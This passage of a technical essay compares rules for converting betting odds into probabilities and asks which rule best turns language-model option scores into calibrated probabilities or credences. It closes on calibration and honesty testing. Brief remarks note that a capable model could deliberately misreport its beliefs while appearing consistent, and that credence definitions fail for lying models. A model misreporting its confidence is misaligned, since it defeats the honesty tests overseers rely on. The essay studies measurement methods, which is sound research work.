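The proportional rule assumes that bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, tested this using average odds from many bookmakers on 84,230 football matches and 58,112 tennis matches. They sorted the possible bets into ten equal groups by the probability the proportional rule gave them. On average, the least likely group lost 17% in football and 23% in tennis, while the most likely group lost 2% and 3%.

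A bet's inverse odds are about 1.20 times its probability of winning if it loses 17% on average, and about 1.02 times if it loses 2%. The inverse odds for a football match add up to about 1.07 on average, so dividing by their total makes the outsiders' probabilities roughly 13% too high and the favourites' roughly 5% too low. For example, an outsider with a true chance of 0.050 would get about 0.056.

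The same bias makes the usual estimate of a bettor's losses too low. The proportional rule predicts an average loss of 6.5% on football bets, but betting the same amount on every outcome of every match would have lost 7.8%.

Favourite-longshot bias doesn't appear in all betting odds. In Asian handicap betting, the weaker team gets a notional head start and people bet on the adjusted result. Whelan and Hegarty (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, found no favourite-longshot bias in these odds, even for the same matches and bookmakers. The bias can also run the other way. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, cite a study by Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton of a betting exchange, where people bet against one another instead of against a bookmaker. The odds on that exchange overstated favourites' chances, so a rule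 that takes more from outsiders would make the probabilities less accurate.

### Shin's rule in football

Most of the earlier comparisons were between Shin's rule and the proportional rule. According to Egidi and colleagues, Erik Štrumbelj found in 2014 that Shin's rule gave the best forecasts overall, ahead of both the proportional rule and regression models fitted to past odds and results. The measure was the ranked probability score, which takes the natural order of outcomes into account. If the home team wins, it penalises a forecast that favoured a draw less than one that favoured an away win.

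Sports economists use betting odds to measure how uncertain a match's result is. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the proportional rule gave biased probabilities and that the differences between rules were large enough to produce contradictory conclusions about that uncertainty.

Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram compared four rules on tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing in 2017. Koning and Zijm report that Shin's rule was more accurate than the proportional rule there too. Their own study covers 18 seasons of the top English and Spanish football leagues, with 6,840 matches in each. They took one bookmaker's odds, converted them with both rules, and looked only at the probability of a home win. If $q$ is the converted probability and $P$ the actual one, their basic model is

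$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Accurate probabilities would give $a=0$ and $b=1$. A value of $b$ above 1 means the converted probabilities are too close to 0.5. Koning and Zijm tested both conditions together, then repeated the test with a flexible curve in place of the straight line. They rejected a rule when the p-value, the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one observed if the rule were accurate, was below 0.01. The last column of the table gives the straight-line estimate of how often home teams won when the rule gave them a probability of 0.70.

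| League | Rule | $a$ | $b$ | p-value, line | p-value, curve | Wins at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Proportional | 0.068 | 1.021 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 72% |
| England | Shin | 0.038 | 0.975 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 70% |
| Spain | Proportional | 0.115 | 1.094 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 74% |
| Spain | Shin | 0.074 | 1.028 | 0.038 | 0.003 | 72% |

Shin's rule comes closer in both leagues, but in Spain it still gives favourites too little probability. Koning and Zijm conclude that Shin's rule is unbiased in England and the proportional rule isn't. That conclusion is fragile, because both rules pass the two English tests in the table. The proportional rule fails only when the model also includes the home team's recent form and whether the match fell on a weekend. The p-values are then 0.007 for the proportional rule and 0.035 for Shin's, so both would fail at the more common threshold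 of 0.05.

### Five bookmakers and 90,014 matches

Goto and colleagues ran a larger comparison that includes the power rule, covering 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons and five bookmakers. Besides the rules already described, they tested a variant of Shin's rule that calculates a separate share of informed bettors for each outcome, from *A family of solutions related to Shin's model for probability forecasts* (Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan, 2025). The table gives the average log loss for the actual result (lower is better). The last column gives the exponent that worked best when Goto and colleagues raised a bookmaker's inverse odds to one fitted power and divided by the total.

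| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Shin, separate shares | Power | Equal-confidence | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 | 1.08 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 | 1.12 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 | 1.15 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 | 1.06 |
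| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 | 1.12 |

The proportional rule has the worst log loss at every bookmaker, but the gaps are tiny. The largest gap between it and the best rule is 0.00126, at Interwetten, where using the best rule instead raises the geometric mean probability given to the actual result from 36.58% to 36.62%. Giving each of the three results a probability of one third would produce a log loss of 1.0986. The proportional rule improves on that by about 0.093 at Interwetten, and the best rule makes this improvement just over 1% larger.

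The gap between the proportional rule and the best rule is widest at Interwetten, where the fitted exponent is highest, and narrowest at Pinnacle, where the exponent is lowest. We would expect this pattern if favourite-longshot bias causes the gap. An exponent of 1 would mean no bias, and all five fitted exponents are above 1.

Goto and colleagues report that their own equal-confidence rule beats the others at most bookmakers. It has the lowest log loss at three of the five, but leads the power rule there by only 0.00001 to 0.00006. The power rule wins at Bet365 and William Hill by 0.00007 and 0.00010. Averaged over the five bookmakers, the power rule's log loss is very slightly lower (1.00384 against 1.00385), so I would call this a tie.

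Goto has also used the equal-confidence rule in entries to an annual basketball forecasting competition, finishing in the top 10% in five of nine contests. The entries also involved other data processing, and Goto and colleagues don't claim that the rule caused the results.

A separate table gives the log loss of the fitted exponent, and comparing the two tables is risky because they probably cover different matches, perhaps because some were set aside for fitting. The fitted rule includes the proportional rule as the case where the exponent is 1, so it couldn't have done worse if both rules had been scored on the matches used for fitting. Yet at Bet365 its log loss is 1.00375, against 1.00372 for the proportional rule. At William Hill, the fitted rule appears to beat the power rule by 0.0011, but easier matches could produce a difference of that size.

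Comparisons within the second table avoid this problem. In that table, the single exponent beat two more flexible regression models at all five bookmakers. Similarly, more complicated corrections to language model scores haven't done clearly better than a fitted temperature.

### Too few draws

One result favours the proportional rule. Goto and colleagues compared the sum of each rule's draw probabilities with the number of draws that occurred, and only the proportional rule was never significantly wrong. At Bet365, all the other rules predicted too few draws. Of these other rules, only Shin's original rule avoided this error at Bet&Win and Interwetten, and only the variant with separate shares made it at Pinnacle and William Hill. The fitted exponent also predicted too few draws at four of the five bookmakers.

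Goto and colleagues suggest that the odds on draws have less favourite-longshot bias than the odds on wins. A draw is rarely the most likely result, so a rule that reduces low probabilities by a larger proportion also reduces those of draws, even if their odds don't need it. Goto and colleagues propose fitting one exponent for draws and another for wins. An earlier study of English football by Deschamps and Gergaud, cited by Koning and Zijm, even found a reversed bias for draws. Koning and Zijm tested only home wins, so they couldn't have detected this problem with draws.

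Lists of answers can also contain an option of this kind. "None of the above" may usually get a low score because a model tends not to choose it, as Kadavath and colleagues found with their largest model. If its score is already too low, a rule that reduces low scores more than high ones will add to the error.

### Good forecasts from a false story

Shin's rule beats the proportional rule in all these comparisons, but this doesn't confirm that informed bettors cause the excess. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, argues that they don't, at least in modern betting on major sports. Shin's formula assumes that bookmakers make no profit on average, so it attributes the whole excess to informed bettors. But the betting company Flutter reported margins of 10.7% and 11.8% for its British and Irish sports betting in 2022 and 2023.

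The simplest case is a match with two equally likely winners, each with inverse odds of $R/2$. Putting $s_i = R/2$ and $q_i = 1/2$ into Shin's equation gives

$$\frac{R}{4} = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{1-z}{4}, \qquad z = R-1$$

The estimated share of informed money is the overround. A bookmaker who added 5% for costs and profit would appear to face 5% informed money even if there was none. Whelan found that the estimated share and the overround had a correlation of 0.99 in football data and 0.97 in tennis data.

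The estimates are also implausible. They average 3.5% for football, but somebody who always knew the winner would have earned an average return of 176% per bet. If informed bettors instead knew the winner only one time in ten and guessed otherwise, they would have to account for 35% of all the money and would still earn about 11% per bet. Whelan notes that one of the best-known professional betting firms reportedly aims for a return of 1% to 3%.

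Whelan then shows that favourite-longshot bias can arise without informed bettors. In this model, a bookmaker knows the true probabilities, has a cost per bet, and sets odds to maximize profit. The bettors are right on average but disagree, and each bets only if the odds look favourable. Those who overrate an outsider keep betting at poor odds, so the bookmaker can take a larger margin from them.

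Suppose the favourite's true chance is 0.90 and the outsider's is 0.10, bettors' beliefs lie evenly within six points of the truth, and the cost is 2% of each bet. The most profitable inverse odds are then 0.939 and 0.128. A bet on the favourite loses 4% on average and a bet on the outsider loses 22%. From these odds, the rules give the favourite the following probabilities:

| Truth | Proportional | Shin | Power |
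|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.924 |

Shin's rule comes closest, although it estimates that 7.5% of the money is informed when none of it is. The rule works here because it lowers the outsider's implied probability by about the right amount, and its rationale of informed betting is irrelevant.

The equal-confidence rule has a similar weakness. Goto and colleagues derive it by assuming that a bookmaker wants the same profit whatever the outcome. Whelan thinks the balance of evidence is against this assumption, and cites court records showing that illegal New York bookmakers took substantial risks on individual events. The rule still forecasts football results about as well as any other rule.

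Shin's formula could still produce good probabilities for language models, even though they contain no informed bettors. But its success in football is evidence that it will work for models only if the distortion in their scores has a similar shape to the distortion in betting odds.

### Profit margins and unfamiliar claims

The excess in betting odds arises because a bookmaker estimates the probabilities of all the outcomes together and then shortens the odds to cover costs and make a profit. Mistakes are expensive, and Whelan describes how bookmakers limit early bets and use them to adjust their odds. Without the margin, the odds usually give a coherent forecast that is close to the truth, so the rule only has to remove the margin.

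When a researcher asks a model about each option separately, the scores include no equivalent of a bookmaker's profit margin, and the model doesn't see the scores it gave to the other options. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the scores' excess over a total of 1 to the model's readiness to accept claims it knows little about. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the size of the excess just by presenting an answer as the model's own. The scores may therefore not contain a coherent forecast to recover.

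The best argument for a common cause is that bettors and language models may make similar errors with probabilities. Koning and Zijm list bettors' misjudgement of probabilities as one explanation of favourite-longshot bias, and they note that people also overestimate the chances of unlikely events outside sport. Zhu and Griffiths found that language models make humanlike errors with probabilities too. If bettors and models both pull low probabilities up towards the middle, both need a correction that takes proportionally more from unlikely options.

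I find this suggestive but not enough to choose a rule. Other explanations of the bias, such as a liking for risk or Whelan's account of disagreement among bettors, have no counterpart in a model. A shared error also doesn't easily explain the handicap odds, where the bias disappears although the matches and bookmakers are the same. If changing the form of a bet can remove the bias, we shouldn't assume that it appears in answers to yes/no questions. Even if the shared error exists, it doesn't lead to any of the bookmakers' formulas. In the simple version of Zhu and Griffiths' explanation, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score and then divides by the total that remains.

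### An excess of 7% and an excess of 100%

The betting comparisons also cover a narrow range of totals. Whelan reports an average overround of 6.9% for football, which means the probabilities implied by the odds add up to 106.9%. The football averages run from 4.8% in the English Premier League to 9.3% in the fourth tier of Scottish football, and the average for tennis is 5.8%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured much higher average totals for language models, between 135% and 315%, and the total in the DINCO question about the Mufti of Tunisia was above 900%.

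Scaling down the scores in the running example to a total of 1.07, roughly the total in football match betting, gives 0.482, 0.321, 0.161 and 0.107. The table shows the probability of A under each rule at the original total and at 1.07.

| Raw total | Proportional | Power | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.464 |
| 2.00 | 0.450 | 0.735 | 0.650 |

At the football total, the three results are within 1.4 percentage points of one another. At a total of 2.00, they differ by up to 28 points, and the power and additive rules have switched order. Rules that nearly agree for small excesses can diverge for larger ones, so evidence that the power rule is slightly better in the first row gives us almost no information about the second.

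In the running example, the power rule uses an exponent of 2.92, which goes far beyond the evidence. The football results never required an exponent above 1.15.

Large excesses make the rules easier to tell apart. If the proportional rule's probabilities were accurate for questions with the running example's scores, the power rule's log loss would be 0.35 higher on average. The proportional rule's would be 0.23 higher if the power rule were accurate instead. Both gaps are more than 170 times the largest one in football. In the first case, about 65 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Rules with more similar probabilities take more questions to distinguish. If the odds-ratio rule were accurate, telling it apart from the power rule would take about 280 questions.

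### Sharpening and flattening

Betting odds are still slightly too flat after division by the total. Goto and colleagues fitted exponents that correspond to temperatures of 0.94 to 0.87, which sharpen the probabilities a little.

Chat models usually need the opposite correction. Hu's temperatures for six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 (exponents of 0.37 to 0.11). If separately elicited scores are overconfident in the same way, even after division, a bookmaker's rule will make them more overconfident. It would turn 0.45 into 0.74 when options scored at 0.45 might be correct only 35% of the time.

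However, Hu's figures come from letter probabilities, which have almost no excess over 1 to remove. They show that those models are overconfident in the letter they choose, but not whether four separate yes/no scores would be too sharp or too flat after being divided by their total. There are reasons to expect both. Division can never give an option more than 1 divided by the total, so on an easy question whose wrong answers also get moderate scores, the right answer's probability will often be too low. On a hard question, division may leave too much probability on an answer that is no better than the other options.

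The experiments by Wang, Ma and Liu on jointly elicited probabilities provide some evidence of such a split. Division did best for both models on the hardest medical questions, but the model's own normalization usually did better elsewhere.

The most important difference between the two problems may be whether the errors all run in the same direction. All five bookmakers' errors did, so a rule that always sharpens improved each bookmaker's forecasts. If a model's scores need sharpening on easy questions and flattening on hard ones, a rule that only sharpens or only flattens will be wrong for one of the two groups.

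### A test on language model scores

None of these betting studies tests its rules on language models, so choosing a good rule for model scores requires direct evidence. In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher would take several thousand multiple-choice questions, ranging from easy to very hard, each with exactly one right answer, and ask the model about every option in a separate prompt. Each prompt should state that exactly one option is right.

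Yes/no probabilities and stated confidence need separate analyses, because a rule could suit one and not the other. It would also help to ask each question in two wordings that produce different totals, such as one that presents the answer as the user's and one that presents it as the model's own. The wording doesn't change which answer is right, so a good rule should give similar probabilities for both.

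The researcher would then apply every rule to the same scores. Software for most of this already exists, since R-universe's *implied 0.6.1*, the current form of Lindstrøm's package, includes the proportional, additive, power, odds-ratio, Shin and equal-confidence rules. Three details need decisions in advance:

- Shin's rule doesn't work for totals below 1, so those questions need their own comparison without it.
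- For the power and odds-ratio rules, the researcher has to lower scores of exactly 1 slightly, and should check whether 0.99 and 0.999 lead to the same conclusion.
- The additive rule's zeros can make the log loss infinite. Mixing 1% of an equal distribution into every rule's output would prevent this. With four options, the lowest possible probability would be 0.0025 and the largest possible loss about 6.

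The main measure would be log loss on the right answer, with the Brier score as a check because it depends less on how the researcher treats probabilities of zero. Every rule converts the same scores, so the researcher can compare the rules' losses question by question, which removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty.

The comparison should also include a rule fitted to outcomes. A useful version lets the exponent depend on the total $R$:

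$$q_i = \frac{s_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j s_j^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln R$$

With $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$, this is the proportional rule. The power rule behaves roughly like a version with $\beta_0 = 1$ and a positive $\beta_1$, because it sharpens more as the total rises. The researcher would fit the two constants on half the questions and score every rule, fitted or not, on the other half. This avoids the problem with the two tables in the football study.

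The results should be split by raw total, for instance below 1, 1 to 1.1, 1.1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2, and above 2, because an overall average could hide opposite effects. Suppose the power rule lowers log loss by 0.02 on half of the questions, which have totals near 1.2, and raises it by 0.10 on the other half, which have totals near 2.5. Log loss would rise by 0.04 overall, but the power rule would still be the better choice for the first half. A user could choose the rule based on the total, since the total is known before the answer is.

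The betting evidence applies directly only to totals between 1 and 1.1, where the rules differ so little that even thousands of questions may not distinguish them. Higher totals matter more. If the fitted exponent at those totals is above 1 and grows with the total, the bookmakers' approach carries over, and the log losses will show which formula comes closest. An exponent near 1 would support simple division, and one below 1 would mean that the bookmakers' rules worsen the model's overconfidence.

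Two lessons from the football study apply here. First, the researcher should include questions with "none of the above" as an option and compare the total probability each rule gives that option with the number of times it is correct, as Goto and colleagues did with draws. Second, someone who has not proposed a rule should run the test, or at least fix its details beforehand. Goto and colleagues found that their own rule did best for most bookmakers. Candila and Scognamillo, in *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market*, also found that their new rule forecast best, but only on the data they had used to develop it.

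## What would make a converted score the model's own credence

Comparing the rules by log loss would show which one's probabilities best fit the right answers, but that rule might not recover what the model believes. If the power rule won, 0.74 would be the best estimate of A's chance of being right in the running example. The model's credence in A could still be 0.45, in which case the model would be underconfident.

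To decide which number is the model's own credence, we need an account of what a credence is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two traditional accounts. Behaviourists take credences to be the probabilities that, together with an agent's preferences, fit its choices, while mentalists take them to be real internal states that help cause those choices. Other philosophers tie a model's credence to its answers when asked, and sceptics doubt that there is a definite number. These views differ on what evidence would favour one conversion over another.

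### A bet on the top answer

A behaviourist could offer the model a contract that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if A is right. If the model's credence in A is $c$, its expected gain is

$$c\,(1-0.60) - (1-c)\,0.60 = c - 0.60$$

With the power rule's 0.74, the model expects to gain 0.14 and should accept. With the proportional rule's 0.45, it expects to lose 0.15 and should refuse. Offering the contract at several prices separates more of the rules:

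| Credence in A | Price 0.50 | Price 0.60 | Price 0.70 | Price 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 0.45 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Shin, 0.55 | accept | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Odds-ratio, 0.64 | accept | accept | refuse | refuse |
| Additive, 0.65 | accept | accept | refuse | refuse |
| Power, 0.74 | accept | accept | accept | refuse |
| Raw score, 0.90 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

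The researcher should also offer contracts on B, C and D, each in its own prompt. If the model would pay up to 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.20 for D, it would spend 2.00 on four contracts that together pay exactly 1. Its choices would then be as incoherent as its scores, and a conversion would have no coherent credences to recover. If its highest prices add up to about 1, the scores' excess over 1 comes from the yes/no scoring, and the best rule is the one that turns those scores into the prices.

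Attitudes to risk can reverse the result of a single bet. Suppose a loss matters $k$ times as much to the model as an equal gain. It should then accept the contract at 0.60 only if

$$c > \frac{0.6k}{0.4 + 0.6k}$$

If $k$ is 2, the credence has to exceed 0.75, so a model with a credence of 0.74 refuses. If $k$ is 0.5, it only has to exceed 0.43, so a model with a credence of 0.45 accepts. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different combinations of beliefs and losses can explain the same choice.

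One remedy is to let the model choose between two bets with the same prize. It can win 1 if A is right, or win 1 if a ball drawn at random from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100 is red. Because the possible payoffs are the same, a model that maximizes expected utility should bet on A exactly when its credence in A exceeds 0.60, whatever its attitude to risk. However, a model might prefer the urn just because its odds are known. The prize is also imaginary, and the model may not treat it as a reason to do anything.

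### Do decisions follow confidence?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stakes for ten models on three sets of questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored 0. The best policy is to answer only if

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1.5 therefore sets the same threshold as a price of 0.60. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their decisions at penalties of 10 or more matched the best policy for their own stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

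Reading credences directly from these choices would be a mistake. With a penalty of 10, answering is justified only if the model's credence in its answer is at least 0.91. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51 on this exam but still answered most questions. A trained habit of answering seems to explain this better than near certainty, which a strict behaviourist would have to infer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

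Abstention follows confidence more closely when the stakes stay fixed and only the questions vary. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and flattened its answer probabilities with a fitted temperature of 4.1. They asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. A 0.1 increase in the earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.77.

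That 0.77 depends on the prompt, which told the model to be safe and warned that some questions might have no right answer (they all had one). In another phase, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. Their fitted curve implies that, with a threshold of 60%, the model would be equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.88. It would abstain about 69% of the time at 0.74 and about 92% of the time at 0.45. A single refusal would therefore be weak evidence that its credence was 0.45, and the researcher would have to estimate the model's general reluctance to answer from many questions.

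The same prompt had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's low abstention rate under the original prompt evidently did not reflect high credence.

Their results also bear on fitted temperatures. Keeling and Street suggest that if any temperature reveals a model's credences, the least arbitrary choice is the one used in training, usually 1. But GPT-4o's flattened probabilities predicted its abstentions better than the raw ones (the measure of fit was 0.153, compared with 0.063). This is some evidence that flattening brings the scores closer to what guides the model, but it is limited because raw probabilities crowd together near 1, and a standard curve may fit them badly whatever the model's credences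 are.

### Whether one number explains many decisions

A stricter test is whether a reported probability reflects all the relevant information the model uses to make its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave four models descriptions of patients. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, then among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should not help predict who has the condition. This holds whatever values the model assigns to the outcomes, provided that those values depend only on the decision and whether the patient has the condition.

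All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the test, so the decisions contained information that the reported probabilities lacked. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Recalibrating the probabilities against the true outcomes didn't fix this, because rescaling a single number can't add information to it. A rule that also uses the scores of rival answers might.

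Passing would not prove that the reported number was the model's belief either. Yamin and colleagues explain that it would show only that the model behaved like some near-rational agent with that belief, and that a capable model could behave this way while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

In newer models, a single number explains decisions well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, comprising one stated probability, two rough ratings of likelihood and 13 yes/no decisions. They then assumed that one hidden number $z$ lay behind all 16, with each decision following

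$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for that kind of decision. For the most capable models, estimates of $z$ from some outputs put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers didn't improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other outputs gave together.

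Smolin and Wilder set the scale of $z$ by the model's stated probability, so good predictions don't show that the scale is right. If the odds of every true credence were a fifth of the stated odds, a different $\alpha$ would produce the same predictions. Finding the right scale requires decisions with a known threshold, so they also told models to act when the probability was above 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. They presented each threshold directly, as a pair of error penalties, and as a bet.

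GPT-5.6 Terra switched from not acting to acting at stated probabilities close to the instructed thresholds. Its stated probabilities were therefore roughly its credences, and converting them would have made them less accurate measures of those credences. Weaker models deviated more from the instructed thresholds, and often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher thresholds for bets.

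The same method could test the conversion rules on multiple-choice questions with high raw totals. For each rule, the table shows the raw score at which a model should start to act if that rule recovers its credences, using the constants from the running example. If the raw scores were the credences, the model would start to act at the instructed threshold.

| Act above | Proportional | Shin | Odds-ratio | Additive | Power |
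|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Low thresholds separate the proportional and power rules best. The comparison assumes that the model applies the thresholds correctly. The researcher could check this on events with known chances, such as draws from an urn.

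### Reading credences from internal states

A mentalist would rather find the state that causes the choices. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small models trained to predict something from a language model's internal activity. Probes can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, but Keeling and Street point out that this doesn't establish belief. A state could carry information about truth without being a degree of confidence. A probe trained on an answer key also has the same problem as a fitted temperature, since it learns to predict what is true, whatever the model believes.

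Kumaran and colleagues instead trained probes to predict Gemma's own confidence from its activity just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variation in its flattened answer probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. These two measures were only weakly correlated, and each helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. This suggests that each reflects only part of a richer internal state, so a conversion based on one of them may miss some of what guides the model. Smolin and Wilder found that one number was enough, but they used different tasks and mostly different models.

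To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to Gemma's internal activity. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one. They derived the patterns by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the gap was small. The patterns may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain, so adding them could change how often Gemma abstains without changing its credence.

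None of this can yet favour 0.74 over 0.45. A probe trained to reproduce a score inherits that score's scale, including any inflation. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues avoids both scores and answer keys by training a probe on statements and their negations. If the probe gives these $q$ and $q'$, training minimizes

$$(q + q' - 1)^2 + \min(q, q')^2$$

The first term rewards coherence and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But for a fair coin, the correct pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, while the wrong pair (1, 0) has a loss of zero. The method therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, so the probe's output is a poor guide to the size of a credence.

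Hess and Levine propose applying several probes to many logically related statements and measuring how far the results are from the nearest coherent probabilities. They would treat this distance as a sign of whether the model has a belief at all, but a large distance could also mean that the probes missed the relevant states. For a mentalist, good evidence for a conversion would be an internal quantity that matches the conversion's output, stays the same when a new prompt raises the raw total, and affects decisions as a probability should.

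### Taking the model's answers as its credences

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define credence by how readily a model assents. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and do the same for dissent:

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent}) + P(\text{dissent})}$$

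This is the first of the two divisions that researchers often apply to yes/no scores. On this definition, if the running example's scores came from such questions, the model's credences would be 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. These would be incoherent, but Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that credences can fail to meet and still be credences. Making the four numbers sum to 1 would therefore change the model's credences instead of recovering them.

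They argue that the standard doesn't apply to every model. A model that has only been pretrained is trained to predict text, and the text contradicts itself, so there is no reason to require the model to be coherent. Training for truthfulness gives a model's internal states a new aim, and incoherent credences serve that aim badly, by the same kind of argument that supports using the nearest coherent forecast. The argument doesn't show which coherent credences the model should have.

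Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it, because words such as "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude. If a model gives 0.05 to "yes", 0.05 to "no" and 0.90 to "unlikely", the formula returns 0.50, even though almost all the probability is on a word that describes a probability below 0.50. This problem matters little when the prompt gets the model to answer only "yes" or "no". Their objection about wording is harder to answer, because "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and neither wording is more correct than the other.

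On this view, stability under rewording is therefore the most relevant evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues raised models' scores by presenting an answer as the model's own. A rule that gave nearly the same probabilities under both presentations would more plausibly report the model's opinion than one that didn't. But stability isn't enough, since a rule that gave every option 0.25 would be perfectly stable.

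Some effects of wording are also too complicated for any rescaling to remove. In seven of Jhang's set-ups, attributing new information to "someone" made the probabilities move in the wrong direction more often.

If stated confidence is the standard, the researcher could compare each rule's output with the probabilities the model states when given all the options together. For example, a joint answer of 0.72, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.02 would favour the power rule. The answer has to be sincere, and Hofweber and colleagues say their definition doesn't work for models that lie.

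### Models without a definite credence

Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. For example, credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in language. They add that even if models have credences, the usual measurement techniques may not track them.

The case for doubt would be strongest if different kinds of evidence still disagreed after researchers had allowed for attitudes to risk and obvious effects of the prompt. They already disagree to some extent. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability of a condition equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning another fact about the patient. Models whose decisions fitted their reported probabilities well didn't necessarily pass this check, so coherence across related questions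 can't replace evidence from decisions.

A model could also have a range of credences instead of a single one. If the highest price it would pay for a bet on A varied from 0.45 to 0.74 between equally reasonable wordings, all the bookmakers' rules in the betting table would give a number within that range, and none could be singled out as the one that matched the model's credence. A user could still choose the rule that best predicted right answers, without claiming that its result was the model's belief.

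Some of the variation may come from assuming that a model has a single credence in each answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same one. A model could therefore have a credence of 0.74 in A after one piece of reasoning and 0.45 after another. To test a conversion against a bet, a researcher should collect the scores and the bet after the same reasoning, or average both over many runs.

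## What each choice does to calibration and honesty tests

Some honesty tests compare the confidence a model expresses with a number calculated from its option scores, so the choice of conversion can determine whether the model passes. Suppose the model in the running example answers A and tells the user it is 70% sure.

| Conversion | Probability of A | "70% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.450 | overclaims by 25 points |
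| Shin | 0.552 | overclaims by 15 |
| Odds-ratio | 0.643 | overclaims by 6 |
| Additive | 0.650 | overclaims by 5 |
| Power | 0.735 | underclaims by about 4 |
| None (raw score) | 0.900 | underclaims by 20 |

The model's scores and its statement are the same in every row. With a tolerance of 10 points, a researcher would fail the model for overclaiming under the proportional rule or Shin's rule, pass it under the odds-ratio, additive and power rules, and fail it for underclaiming with the raw score.

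### Calibration results and rankings

Calibration tests compare converted scores with correct answers, and the choice of conversion rule can change which model does better. Suppose model X gives the running example's scores on every question, and its top answer is right 60% of the time. Model Y gives its top answer 0.60, and that answer is right 70% of the time. Y's scores already sum to 1, so no rule for removing an excess changes them.

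| Model and rule | Top probability | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
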